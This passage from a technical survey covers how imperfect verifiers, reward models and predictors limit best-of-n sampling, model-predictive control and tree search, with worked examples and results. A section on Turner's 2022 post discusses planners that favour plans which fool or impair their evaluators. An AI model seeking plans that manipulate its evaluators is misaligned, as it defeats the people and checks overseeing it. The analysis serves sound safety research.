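Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling most. If f fell to 0.001, the ceiling would be 90%, while raising τ to 1 would only bring it to 50%. A 90% ceiling requires f to be about a tenth of p, so if one candidate in a million is correct, the verifier can wrongly accept only about one incorrect candidate in ten million. A proof checker can be that reliable, but tests and language-model judges usually aren't, which limits how well a planner can do by sampling from a weak generator.

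Drawing more candidates after the first acceptance doesn't help either, because the next accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct than the first. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping each task at its first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget without reducing success.

A strict verifier can lower the success rate when there are few candidates. On a set of software repairs, Iyengar found that an AI agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. The rate fell to 25.1% when the attempt was submitted only if a language model gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct, because the verifier rejected some working repairs and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a strict verifier became worthwhile.

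The accuracy of majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, can also level off early as samples are added. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, it stayed near 43% while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reached 98%. When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more samples make majority voting more likely to choose it.

### Stronger generators and extra judges

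The false acceptance rate f depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in 2024 that imperfect unit tests cap what resampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small. They also found that wrong programs from more accurate models tend to pass the tests more often. Iyengar repeated this comparison on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

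A better generator also has a higher p, so the ceiling can still rise. But a value of f measured on one generator may be much too low for the next. Iyengar found that adjusting the acceptance threshold for each generator removed the effect for verifiers that give a numerical score, but tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust.

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces f if they make different mistakes, but can increase it if most of them make the same ones. In Iyengar's example, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of the more convincing 60% of wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other 40%. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a large panel accepts about 60%, because the majority almost always accepts the more convincing group and rejects the rest. If 40% of all answers are correct, and the judges always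 agree about those and accept 90% of them, the ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with a large panel.

The general condition follows from the ceiling formula. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k judges. The panel lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

Iyengar measured these ratios for eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a smaller set of the competition problems, nine votes multiplied acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. A third of the wrong answers had convinced at least six of the eight judges. The extra votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the overall success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra votes multiplied acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct answers by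 1.07. With 64 candidates per question, success rose by 4.8 percentage points.

### When the highest score wins

If the verifier gives a numerical score, the planner can submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this as a competition between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one.

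Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and standard deviation σw. With few samples, the means matter most, so the planner benefits from extra samples if correct answers score higher on average. With many samples, the upper tails decide. By the formula for the optimizer's curse, the highest correct score is about μc + σc√(2 ln n) and the highest wrong score about μw + σw√(2 ln n). If wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, their highest score eventually catches up, at

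n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change n* greatly. Accuracy falls beyond the best number of samples and, in this model, eventually approaches zero.

The formula gives only a rough crossover point. Apart from lower-order corrections, it treats correct and wrong answers as equally common, so it can be far off when correct answers are rare. In the example where n* is about 3,000, suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. If only 1% of answers are correct, the highest-scoring answer is typically wrong at every sample size, even far below 3,000. A few extra samples would still help at first, but accuracy would peak at a low level.

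Yano and colleagues scored large sets of language-model answers with six reward models, which are networks trained to rate answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but for most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Under those conditions, drawing more samples raises accuracy at first and later lowers it. If correct answers have a higher average score and their scores are at least as spread out as those of wrong answers, accuracy keeps rising toward 100%, though more slowly than coverage does.

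They also propose a way to stop sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, the program fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. It stops if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of samples already drawn. With the reward model most prone to the problem, this raised accuracy and saved computation on the tasks where extra samples hurt accuracy. The method can fail if the higher-scoring group consists of wrong answers, as it might when most wrong answers repeat one convincing mistake.

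Robot planning can show the same pattern. Jia and colleagues collected 30 recorded action sequences for each of 168 simulated tasks and had a learned model choose from random subsets of them. As the subset grew from one sequence to five to thirty, the share of tasks with at least one successful sequence in the subset rose from 45% to 77% to 95%. The share of tasks solved by the model's choice rose from 45% to 54%, then fell to 50%. In the third of tasks where the model ranked the sequences worst, the share solved fell from 42% with one sequence to 32% with thirty. In the third where it ranked them best, the share solved rose from 47% to 63%.

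### Plans that fool the evaluator

Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that a planner searching all possible plans for the one with the highest evaluation would face a much worse problem than ordinary forecasting errors. Some plans would probably score extremely high by fooling the evaluator, and the search would favour them over plans that are merely good. In one of Turner's examples, a planner is supposed to produce diamonds, and a group of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years evaluating each plan. There are so many possible plans that one probably contains a sequence of actions that impairs the evaluators and makes them report a huge number.

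How serious this is depends on how large the rarest errors are. With ten actions and 100 steps, there are 10^100 plans. If the evaluator's errors were independent and normal, the largest would be only about 21 standard deviations. If instead the chance of an error above x fell as 1/x², the largest would be around 10^50. Distributions like the second, where extreme values are much more likely, are called heavy-tailed. Turner's argument relies on something like heavy-tailed errors, which seem plausible for evaluators that a plan can manipulate.

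Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- Planning is useful, so people will build systems that plan, and someone has to make those systems safe. Turner replied that planning itself is fine. The mistake is to build a system whose goal is a high evaluation, when its goal should be the thing that the evaluation is about.
- A system that doesn't maximise would lose to one that does. Turner replied that maximising over all plans wastes effort, because the system has to defend its evaluator against manipulative plans that its own search keeps finding. A sensible system would never look at most of them.
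- Picking the best of the plans that remain is still maximising, and some of those may also fool the evaluator. People search far less widely and still fall for scams and cults. Turner accepted that some risk remains but thought it much smaller, since people often compare only two or three plans and do most of the work in coming up with them.
- Charitable funders evaluate many proposals, some written to exploit them, and respond by making their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world that already contains such applicants, but wouldn't design a new system to include them.

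Another commenter suggested that a planner could predict the result of its own search method. If it predicted that searching every plan would lead it to one its evaluator overrates, it would choose a different method.

The danger seems to be a matter of degree, as argued in the objection about restricted search. A planner that compares three sensible timetables has little chance of finding one that its forecaster wrongly rates highly. But comparing only a few candidates gives little protection if training has already rewarded the generator for high evaluations. Like the self-judging models in the previous section, the generator may have learned to produce plans that fool the evaluator, so even the first candidate could do so.

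### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to rank fewer candidates, but this lowers coverage. A pilot run with known outcomes can show how many to rank. Iyengar's method estimates p, τ and f from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, and uses them to choose the number of samples, the generators and the amount of checking. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot needs correct labels and must use the same generator as the final system. It can also show which selector to use. On MATH-500, a score that combined many weak verifiers picked correct answers 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same score picked correct answers only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge.

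**Pessimistic scores** lower a candidate's score according to how uncertain it is. Suppose timetables average 20,000 passengers with a standard deviation of 1,000. Forecasts for timetable A have a standard error of 300, and those for B, an unusual design, have a standard error of 2,000. A's forecast is 21,000 and B's is 22,000. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecast's distance from the average by

1,000² / (1,000² + error²),

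which gives A about 20,900 and B 20,400, so the department should choose A. If the errors were the same size for both, the correction would make the forecasts more realistic but leave the ranking unchanged. A more cautious planner can subtract a further penalty for uncertainty. Either method can reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar, and both depend on knowing how large the errors are, which is hardest for unfamiliar plans.

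**Quantilizers** choose at random from the top fraction q of the generator's plans, ranked by score. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the generator. If one plan in a million is a disaster that scores extremely well, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disaster in each decision. A planner that picked the highest-scoring of a billion plans would almost certainly pick a disaster.

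Best-of-n sampling gives the same guarantee when n is 100, since a set of 100 draws has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a disaster. A quantilizer can draw many more candidates to estimate where the top 1% begins without weakening the guarantee, but it rarely picks exceptional plans. If only one plan in a million is good enough, a random plan from the top 1% has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The guarantee also depends on the generator rarely proposing disasters, and a small risk per decision adds up over many decisions.

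**Staying near the generator** extends this idea by limiting how much the planner may change the generator's probabilities overall. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) divides the planner's probability of an answer by the generator's and requires this ratio, averaged over the planner's answers, to be at most β. The paper calls this a coverage constraint, but "coverage" here does not mean trying at least one good candidate.

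If 1% of the generator's answers are correct, a planner that always answers correctly must make those answers 100 times as likely, which requires β = 100. With β = 10, even a perfect verifier can't raise accuracy above 31%. A small β protects against errors on unusual answers, but it also prevents the planner from relying fully on rare good ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues find three regimes as the limit loosens. At first, the gap between the planner and the best policy within the limit grows, because that policy improves quickly. After that, a sufficiently accurate verifier can narrow the gap, and eventually further loosening makes no difference. The relevant measure of the verifier's accuracy is τ − f. For a planner that submits the first accepted candidate under a loose limit, the gap is

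(1 − p) · (1 − p(τ − f)/s),

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a draw. With the earlier values of p = 0.01, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this is 52 percentage points, which agrees with the 48% ceiling. The planner needs about 53 draws on average to get its first acceptance.

Their version of **rejection sampling** sometimes accepts a candidate that the verifier has rejected. This gives up some apparent quality to keep the planner closer to the generator, within a tighter limit. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that such methods suit tight limits and that best-of-n suits loose ones.

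Yano and colleagues describe related work on the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the regret of best-of-n sampling as a balance between the gains from more candidates and the harm from errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues (2024) argued that when those errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty for moving away from the generator can't remove that harm. According to Hsu and colleagues (2026), choosing high-scoring candidates works well when the errors are light-tailed, but pessimism is needed when they are heavy-tailed.

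**Better verifiers** raise the ceiling. In the earlier example, suppose the planner adds a second verifier and requires both to accept. The second has the same error rates as the first, but its mistakes are independent. Together they accept 81% of correct candidates and one in 10,000 wrong ones, so the ceiling rises from 48% to 99%. The planner needs slightly more candidates because it rejects 19% of the correct ones instead of 10%. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the ceiling stays at 48%.

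A second check also helps when the score is a forecast. The transit department could rank thousands of timetables with a fast forecaster and then run the best ten through a slower, independent simulator. If the simulator is unbiased, its estimate for the forecaster's top choice avoids the optimizer's curse, because the department didn't use that estimate to choose the timetable. If the department instead picks the timetable with the highest of the ten new estimates, that estimate will again tend to be too high, but with N = 10 the expected overestimate is at most about 1.5 times the simulator's standard error.

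## Plan a few steps, act, and plan again

When a plan has many steps, the planner can test its predictions against the world while it acts. Model-predictive control (MPC) plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes what happened and plans again. For each decision, the planner

1. samples a set of action sequences, each N steps long,
2. uses the predictor to roll each sequence forward from the current state,
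3. scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and an estimate of the final state's value,
4. samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats steps 2 and 3 several times,
5. carries out the first action of the best sequence,
6. observes the new state and starts again.

The score in step 3 is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(N−1) r_(N−1) + γ^N Q(s_N, π(s_N)),

where s_N is the predicted final state, π is a policy and Q is its value function. The last term stands in for everything beyond the horizon. TD-MPC2, a leading system that learns the model, the policy and the value function together, uses this score with a horizon of only three steps. Systems that plan from images usually use the predicted distance to the goal instead.

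### Inside one search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common choice for steps 1 to 4. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, lists the published settings for LeWorldModel on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. A plan consists of 25 commands with two numbers each, or 50 numbers in all. In each round, the planner

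1. draws 300 plans, taking each of the 50 numbers from its own normal distribution (typically with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the first round),
2. predicts where each plan would end and scores it,
3. keeps the 30 best plans,
4. computes the mean and standard deviation of each number across those 30 plans, and draws from these new distributions in the next round.

Thirty rounds take 9,000 evaluations. The planner can then use the final means as its plan.

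A simple case shows why CEM needs so many rounds. If the score rose in proportion to only one of the 50 numbers, the best 30 plans would average about 1.75 on that number, and the search would make fast progress. If all 50 mattered equally, the best 30 would average only about 0.25 on each, and chance alone would shift each average by about 0.18. CEM also needs partly successful plans to score higher than failed ones. When nearly all plans score the same, as in the N-chain, the 30 it selects are no better than the rest. The distributions also narrow with each round, so the search can settle on a mediocre plan.

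Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) differs mainly in step 4. CEM counts all the plans it keeps equally, while MPPI gives plan i a weight proportional to

exp(τ · (score of plan i − best score)).

With τ = 0.5, a plan that scores 2 points below the best gets 37% of the best plan's weight, and one 10 points below gets under 1%. TD-MPC2's version scores 512 sequences in each of six rounds and keeps the best 64. Its policy proposes 24 of the 512, and the search starts from the previous decision's plan, shifted by one step. After the last round, it draws one of the 64 at random according to their weights and carries out its first action.

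### Why replanning asks less of the predictor and the search

Suppose a robot must make ten moves and has ten options each time. Trying every complete plan takes ten billion evaluations. If the score of a three-step plan reliably shows whether the robot is on course, the robot can try all 1,000 three-step plans, make one move and repeat, for 10,000 evaluations in total. The later moves in each plan can be poor, because the robot plans again before making them.

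Observation also helps correct prediction errors. Suppose a robot must travel 10 metres, its predictor predicts that each command moves it up to 1 metre, and it actually moves only 90% as far as predicted. If it carries out ten 1-metre commands without measuring its progress, it stops a metre short. If it measures the remaining distance before each command, it is within a centimetre of the goal after twelve commands. If the robot moves k times as far as predicted, each command multiplies the remaining distance by |1 − k| once the goal is within 1 metre. The robot converges on the goal for any k between 0 and 2, so even a predictor that is off by half is good enough. If k is negative, because the predictor has the direction wrong, every new plan takes the robot farther away.

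Looking more often helped in experiments on real robots. The robot policy in *PACE* (2026) outputs 50 actions at a time. A robot arm placing objects on a plate succeeded 87% of the time when it looked again after every 5 actions and 82% when it looked after every 25. A rule that varied the interval reached 88%, with about 85% fewer calls to the policy than the fixed 5-action interval. This policy does no search, but a search planner also has to choose how long to act before looking again.

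Looking again can also limit the damage from a bad plan. In *JustRUA* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 controlled a robot arm through a conventional motion planner, which occasionally returned an unstable plan that swung the arm wildly. The researchers made the arm stop after at most 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, so that GPT-6 could look before continuing. This did not make the motion planner more accurate, but it kept bad plans from running to the end.

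These advantages depend on frequent feedback, on mistakes that the planner can undo, and on actions simple enough to search. Replanning helps much less in several situations:

- **Irreversible steps.** If each of 100 steps carries a 1% chance of a mistake that the robot can't undo, such as dropping a glass, the robot finishes only 37% of the time, however often it replans.
- **Rewards beyond the horizon.** At the warehouse fork from earlier, a planner that looks one step ahead and has no value estimate finds 5 points on the left and nothing on the right, so it goes left and misses the 10-point delivery.
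- **Actions with many dimensions.** A short horizon reduces the number of steps to search, but a humanoid robot with two hands still has dozens of joints to set at each step.
- **Slow or expensive feedback.** A city can adjust a timetable every few months, but it can't rebuild its bus network each week to see what happens.
- **A wrong score.** Observing the world corrects the planner's estimate of where it is. If the score favours the wrong direction, the planner will choose that direction again from the new position.

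### When search makes an agent worse

Chang and colleagues tested what MPC adds by switching it on and off in two similar systems. TD-MPC2 normally uses MPC, while MR.Q takes its actions directly from a policy and learns a similar model only to obtain useful summaries of states. The two models were about equally accurate.

Adding MPC to MR.Q lowered its performance on 16 of 17 tasks, while TD-MPC2 did better with MPC than without it on 12 of the same 17. Across the 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, MPC cut MR.Q's average score from 0.84 to 0.65. On one of these tasks, in which a humanoid has to stand up and stay standing, MR.Q's estimates of the value of plans were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet MPC lowered MR.Q's score on that task by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

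Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function. Both systems train it with the earlier equation for Qπ, so the target for each update includes the value of the action the policy π would take in the next state. When MPC controls the agent, the training data contain MPC's actions, and the agent may rarely have tried the policy's action. If Q overrates that action, little in the data corrects the error, and training spreads it to earlier states. The optimizer's curse then recurs, because the search favours plans that end in overrated states.

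Their measurements fit this account. Adding MPC to MR.Q produced overestimates on nearly every task, with the smallest on the one task where MPC helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimates were large on the tasks where it did better without MPC.

The most direct repair would be to compute the target with MPC as well, but that would take a separate search for each of the 256 examples in a training batch. Other researchers have trained the policy to imitate the search. Chang and colleagues point out that the search's choices change quickly during training, which makes them hard to imitate. Their own system, MRS.Q, adds MPC to MR.Q and trains ten value functions, then uses the lowest of the ten estimates:

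Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

It also uses the lowest of the ten functions' estimates for the last term of a plan's score. The estimates tend to be close together for familiar actions and further apart for unfamiliar ones, so taking the minimum works like the pessimistic scores in the previous section.

They compared the systems on more than 50 tasks in four benchmarks. Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, which scores 1.

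| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with MPC | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q had the highest average on three of the four benchmarks. Its leads on Gym and on the humanoid without hands are within the margin of error. Its lead on the humanoid with hands is large, with the next best system scoring 0.44. On DeepMind Control it lost to BMPC, which trains its policy to imitate the search and scored 0.86. MRS.Q also scored slightly below MR.Q without search, so on that benchmark the repair removed most of the harm from searching but produced no gain.

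Changing one component at a time gives the best evidence that overestimation was the cause. MRS.Q's score on the humanoid with hands fell by 0.40 when it used two value functions instead of ten, and by 0.19 when it kept all ten but scored plans by their average instead of their minimum. Using the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised its average score on all four benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.11, although some of these gains are within the margin of error. All the tasks are simulated and have continuous actions, and the search covers only three steps, so the results may not carry over to longer plans.

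Overestimation may be worse when the agent can't act at all during training. Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 only on recorded expert runs of Push-T. It succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 94% for LeWorldModel. They suspect that its planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, and that the predictor's estimates for those actions were wrong. An agent that learns while acting would try some of those actions and record how they turned out.

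### Learning how to improve a plan

CEM applies the same update rule to every problem, however many it has solved before. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network called RP1 to do the updating. RP1 starts from a plan in which every number is zero. In each round it

1. rolls the plan forward with the predictor,
2. uses a value network to estimate how many steps would remain to the goal,
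3. calculates how that estimate would change with each number in the plan,
4. feeds the plan, the estimate and these gradients to the trained network, which outputs a change to the plan.

The trained network receives neither the camera image nor the goal, so it has to learn how to improve plans instead of memorising what to do in each situation. RP1 uses nine rollouts of the predictor per decision, while CEM uses 9,000. The table compares their success rates with LeWorldModel as the predictor.

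| Task | CEM, distance score | CEM, value network | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13% | 73% | 99% |
| Two-jointed arm, tight tolerance | 80% | 63% | 95% |
| Moving a cube, goal 25 steps away | 74% | 80% | 93% |
| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58% | 78% | 85% |

The cube results look better than they are, because doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time at 25 steps and 45% at 100. In the two rooms, most of the improvement over ordinary CEM came from the value network. On the arm, the same value network made CEM worse, but RP1 did best with it. These results don't show whether CEM failed to find the better plans or found plans that the value network overrated.

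RP1 uses a thousandth as many rollouts as CEM, but it is only 13 times faster for a single planner because a graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's plans at once. When 50 planners share one processor, RP1 is 67 times faster.

A planner trained against a fixed predictor also learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. In the cube task, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planner, added its attempts to the predictor's training data, and retrained both. Success at 25 steps rose from 93% to 95% with LeWorldModel and from 85% to 93% with a second predictor, PLDM. RP1 also needs retraining for every new predictor and goal distance. It does much of its searching during training, so it saves computation only if it then makes many similar decisions.

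### When more planning stops helping

CEM's usual 9,000 evaluations are often more than a task needs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for smaller budgets that worked about as well. They ran the planner with the small and the full budget from the same starting positions and counted the attempts that succeeded with only one of the two. They accepted the smaller budget once the results made it likely that any loss in performance was within a set tolerance.

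On Push-T, a planner called INTACT solved 96% of the development tasks with either 2,400 or 9,000 evaluations, though its actions differed between the two budgets. The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search, depending on the model and the task. LeWorldModel needed 13% for moving a cube and 80% for the two-jointed arm. With a faster version of LeWorldModel, however, the smaller budget lowered success on Push-T from 95% to 89%.

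INTACT needed only one of its thirty search rounds, or 3.3% of the full budget, on three of its four tasks. A trained network proposes actions, so the search starts from good candidates. On the two-jointed arm, the full search succeeded 85% of the time and the single round 100%. The later rounds apparently replaced good proposals with plans that scored better but succeeded less often.

Chen examined how extra planning can hurt within a single decision, using a small network that, like RP1, improves a plan through repeated updates. Chen replayed the same opening moves in eight Push-T scenes with two predictors, gave the next decision 4, 8 or 12 updates, and gave every later decision 8. The planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 cases, respectively. In one case, the plan from 4 updates had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plan from 12 updates had a lower predicted cost of 10.3,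 but the attempt failed. All the differences came from one scene, so the experiment shows that extra planning can hurt but provides little evidence of how often it does.

Chen also compared complete planners on 16 other scenes. LePlanner, an existing learned planner, solved all 16 in 5.7 seconds of total computation. Chen's network solved 8 in 59 seconds, gradient descent solved 7 in 218 seconds, and a variant of CEM solved 2 in 49 seconds. The CEM variant searched much less than the published settings allow, so the comparison is unfair to CEM, but it shows that a well-trained planner can do very well with little search.

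### Robots that plan with video models

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta system that applied CEM to real robot arms. Its predictor learned first from internet video, then from about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the planner looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to that picture, carries it out and plans again. Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, with 800 samples in each of ten rounds. With Cosmos, a video-generating model, as the predictor, the same method took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples.

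In two laboratories that weren't in the training data, the arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. But the planner looked only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people did the long-range planning by giving it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between pictures on a fixed schedule.

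Its successor, RoboJEPA, works from a single picture of the final state. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained its predictors, which have up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. The largest takes several seconds to plan, using multiple processors. On a real arm, it succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions without searching, managed 5%, 0% and 53%. The two systems differ in their training and in how they receive goals, so their results aren't directly comparable. RoboJEPA still draws its candidate actions from a uniform distribution, and INTACT's results suggest that a trained generator could improve it considerably.

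Larger RoboJEPA models predicted better and generally planned better, so accuracy was a useful guide to planning ability within this family of models. However, this relationship depended on how many steps ahead the models were trained to predict. When they were trained to predict only two steps ahead, some small models beat larger ones at reaching around an obstacle. After Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps, success on that task rose much more predictably with the amount of training. Prediction error is less useful for telling which attempts will fail. Maes and colleagues found that successful and failed attempts at Push-T had largely overlapping prediction errors.

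Two other projects have improved on V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's video model, by changing what the predictor represents. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) divides a scene into objects and solved 86% of a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing V-JEPA 2.1's predictor while keeping the same image features and score raised its success to 58%. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds touch information. Its planner grasped and lifted an object without squeezing too hard in 43 of 50 scenes, while a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 with the same CEM settings did so in 27.

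## Guide a tree search with learned moves and values

Board games show how much a planner needs besides a good predictor. In chess and Go, the rules determine the exact position that follows any move, so a beginner has the same perfect predictor as a world champion. The difference in their strength has to come from which moves they consider and how well they judge the resulting positions.

The rules alone help little with either. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 730 million ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. Unless one of those lines ends the game, the rules don't indicate who is winning.

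*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which fills both gaps with one neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs and the rules of the game to build a tree of positions, adding one position at a time and going deeper along the lines of play that look best. The MPC planners in the previous section instead compare whole action sequences of a fixed length.

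### One simulation at a time

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. In each simulation, the program

1. starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest selection score, until it takes a move it hasn't tried before,
2. uses the rules to work out the new position and adds it to the tree,
3. runs the network on the new position to get move probabilities and a value, or uses the actual result if the game has ended,
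4. goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in each move's average.

The program reverses the value at each level on the way up, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. The selection score in step 1 is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much weight the policy gets. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried.

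Suppose a position has three moves, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The example uses c = 1.25. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the starting value for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. After 25 visits, √N is 5.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
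| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.179 | 0.779 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.313 | 0.713 |

A has the best average, but the search follows B because it has tried B only four times. If this simulation ends in a position worth 0.30, B's average falls to (4 × 0.50 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.46. B's selection score is then 0.779, just below A's new score of 0.782, so the next simulation goes through A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a move with few visits could have a high average by luck.

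The policy matters most for moves the search hasn't tried. In MuZero, such a move starts with Q = 0, so its selection score is c · P · √N. If the best move tried so far is worth 0.6, a move with a probability of 2% gets its first visit after about 600 simulations. With c fixed at 1.25, a move with a probability of 0.1% would need about 230,000. MuZero raises c slowly as visits accumulate, but the move would still need over 50,000. A search of 800 simulations would never try that move, even if it won the game immediately.

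### Training the network on the search's choices

AlphaZero starts with a network that knows nothing about the game and trains it on games the program plays against itself. For each position, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves, written π, and who eventually won, written z. It then adjusts the network's probabilities p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over moves a,

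plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term makes the value a better forecast of the result. The second makes the policy more like the search. If the three moves above ended with 560, 200 and 40 visits, training would push the policy from 60%, 30% and 10% toward 70%, 25% and 5%. The next search then starts with better suggestions and can improve on them again.

The rules of the game determine who won, so this loop avoids the main weakness of language models that train on their own judgments. But it can overlook good moves. The target for a move that the search never visits is zero, so training makes the policy even less likely to suggest it. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities at the top of the tree during training.

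Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, and the program played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time.

### What the policy, the value and the search each add

Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated parts of AlphaZero and of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, in one tournament. The policy-only player takes the most probable move. The value-only player evaluates the position after each legal move and takes the move that leads to the best value.

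| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56% | 82% | 96% |
| Leela Chess Zero, rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, puzzles solved | 89% | 96% | 99.6% |

All of these players had the same perfect predictor. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value-only rating and 440 to Leela's. Leela's policy alone was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, a larger difference than either gain from search.

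In Go, search added even more. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, also learned only by playing itself. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. Its network alone had an Elo rating of about 3,055. With search, its rating was 5,185, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). If the Elo formula held over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

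A good network also lets the search examine far fewer positions. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. These counts somewhat overstate AlphaZero's efficiency, since each of its evaluations takes much more computation and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware.

Silver and colleagues suggest another reason for the result. AlphaZero averages the values of many positions below a move, so errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each player always picks the best-scoring move. This can carry the largest error up to the current position, as in the optimizer's curse.

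Later results suggest that this problem is smaller than it first seemed. Stockfish has since adopted a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions and kept its alpha-beta search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. A fast evaluation with a very large search can therefore beat a slower evaluation with a selective search, at least under the conditions of that rating list.

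### Paying for strength in training or at each move

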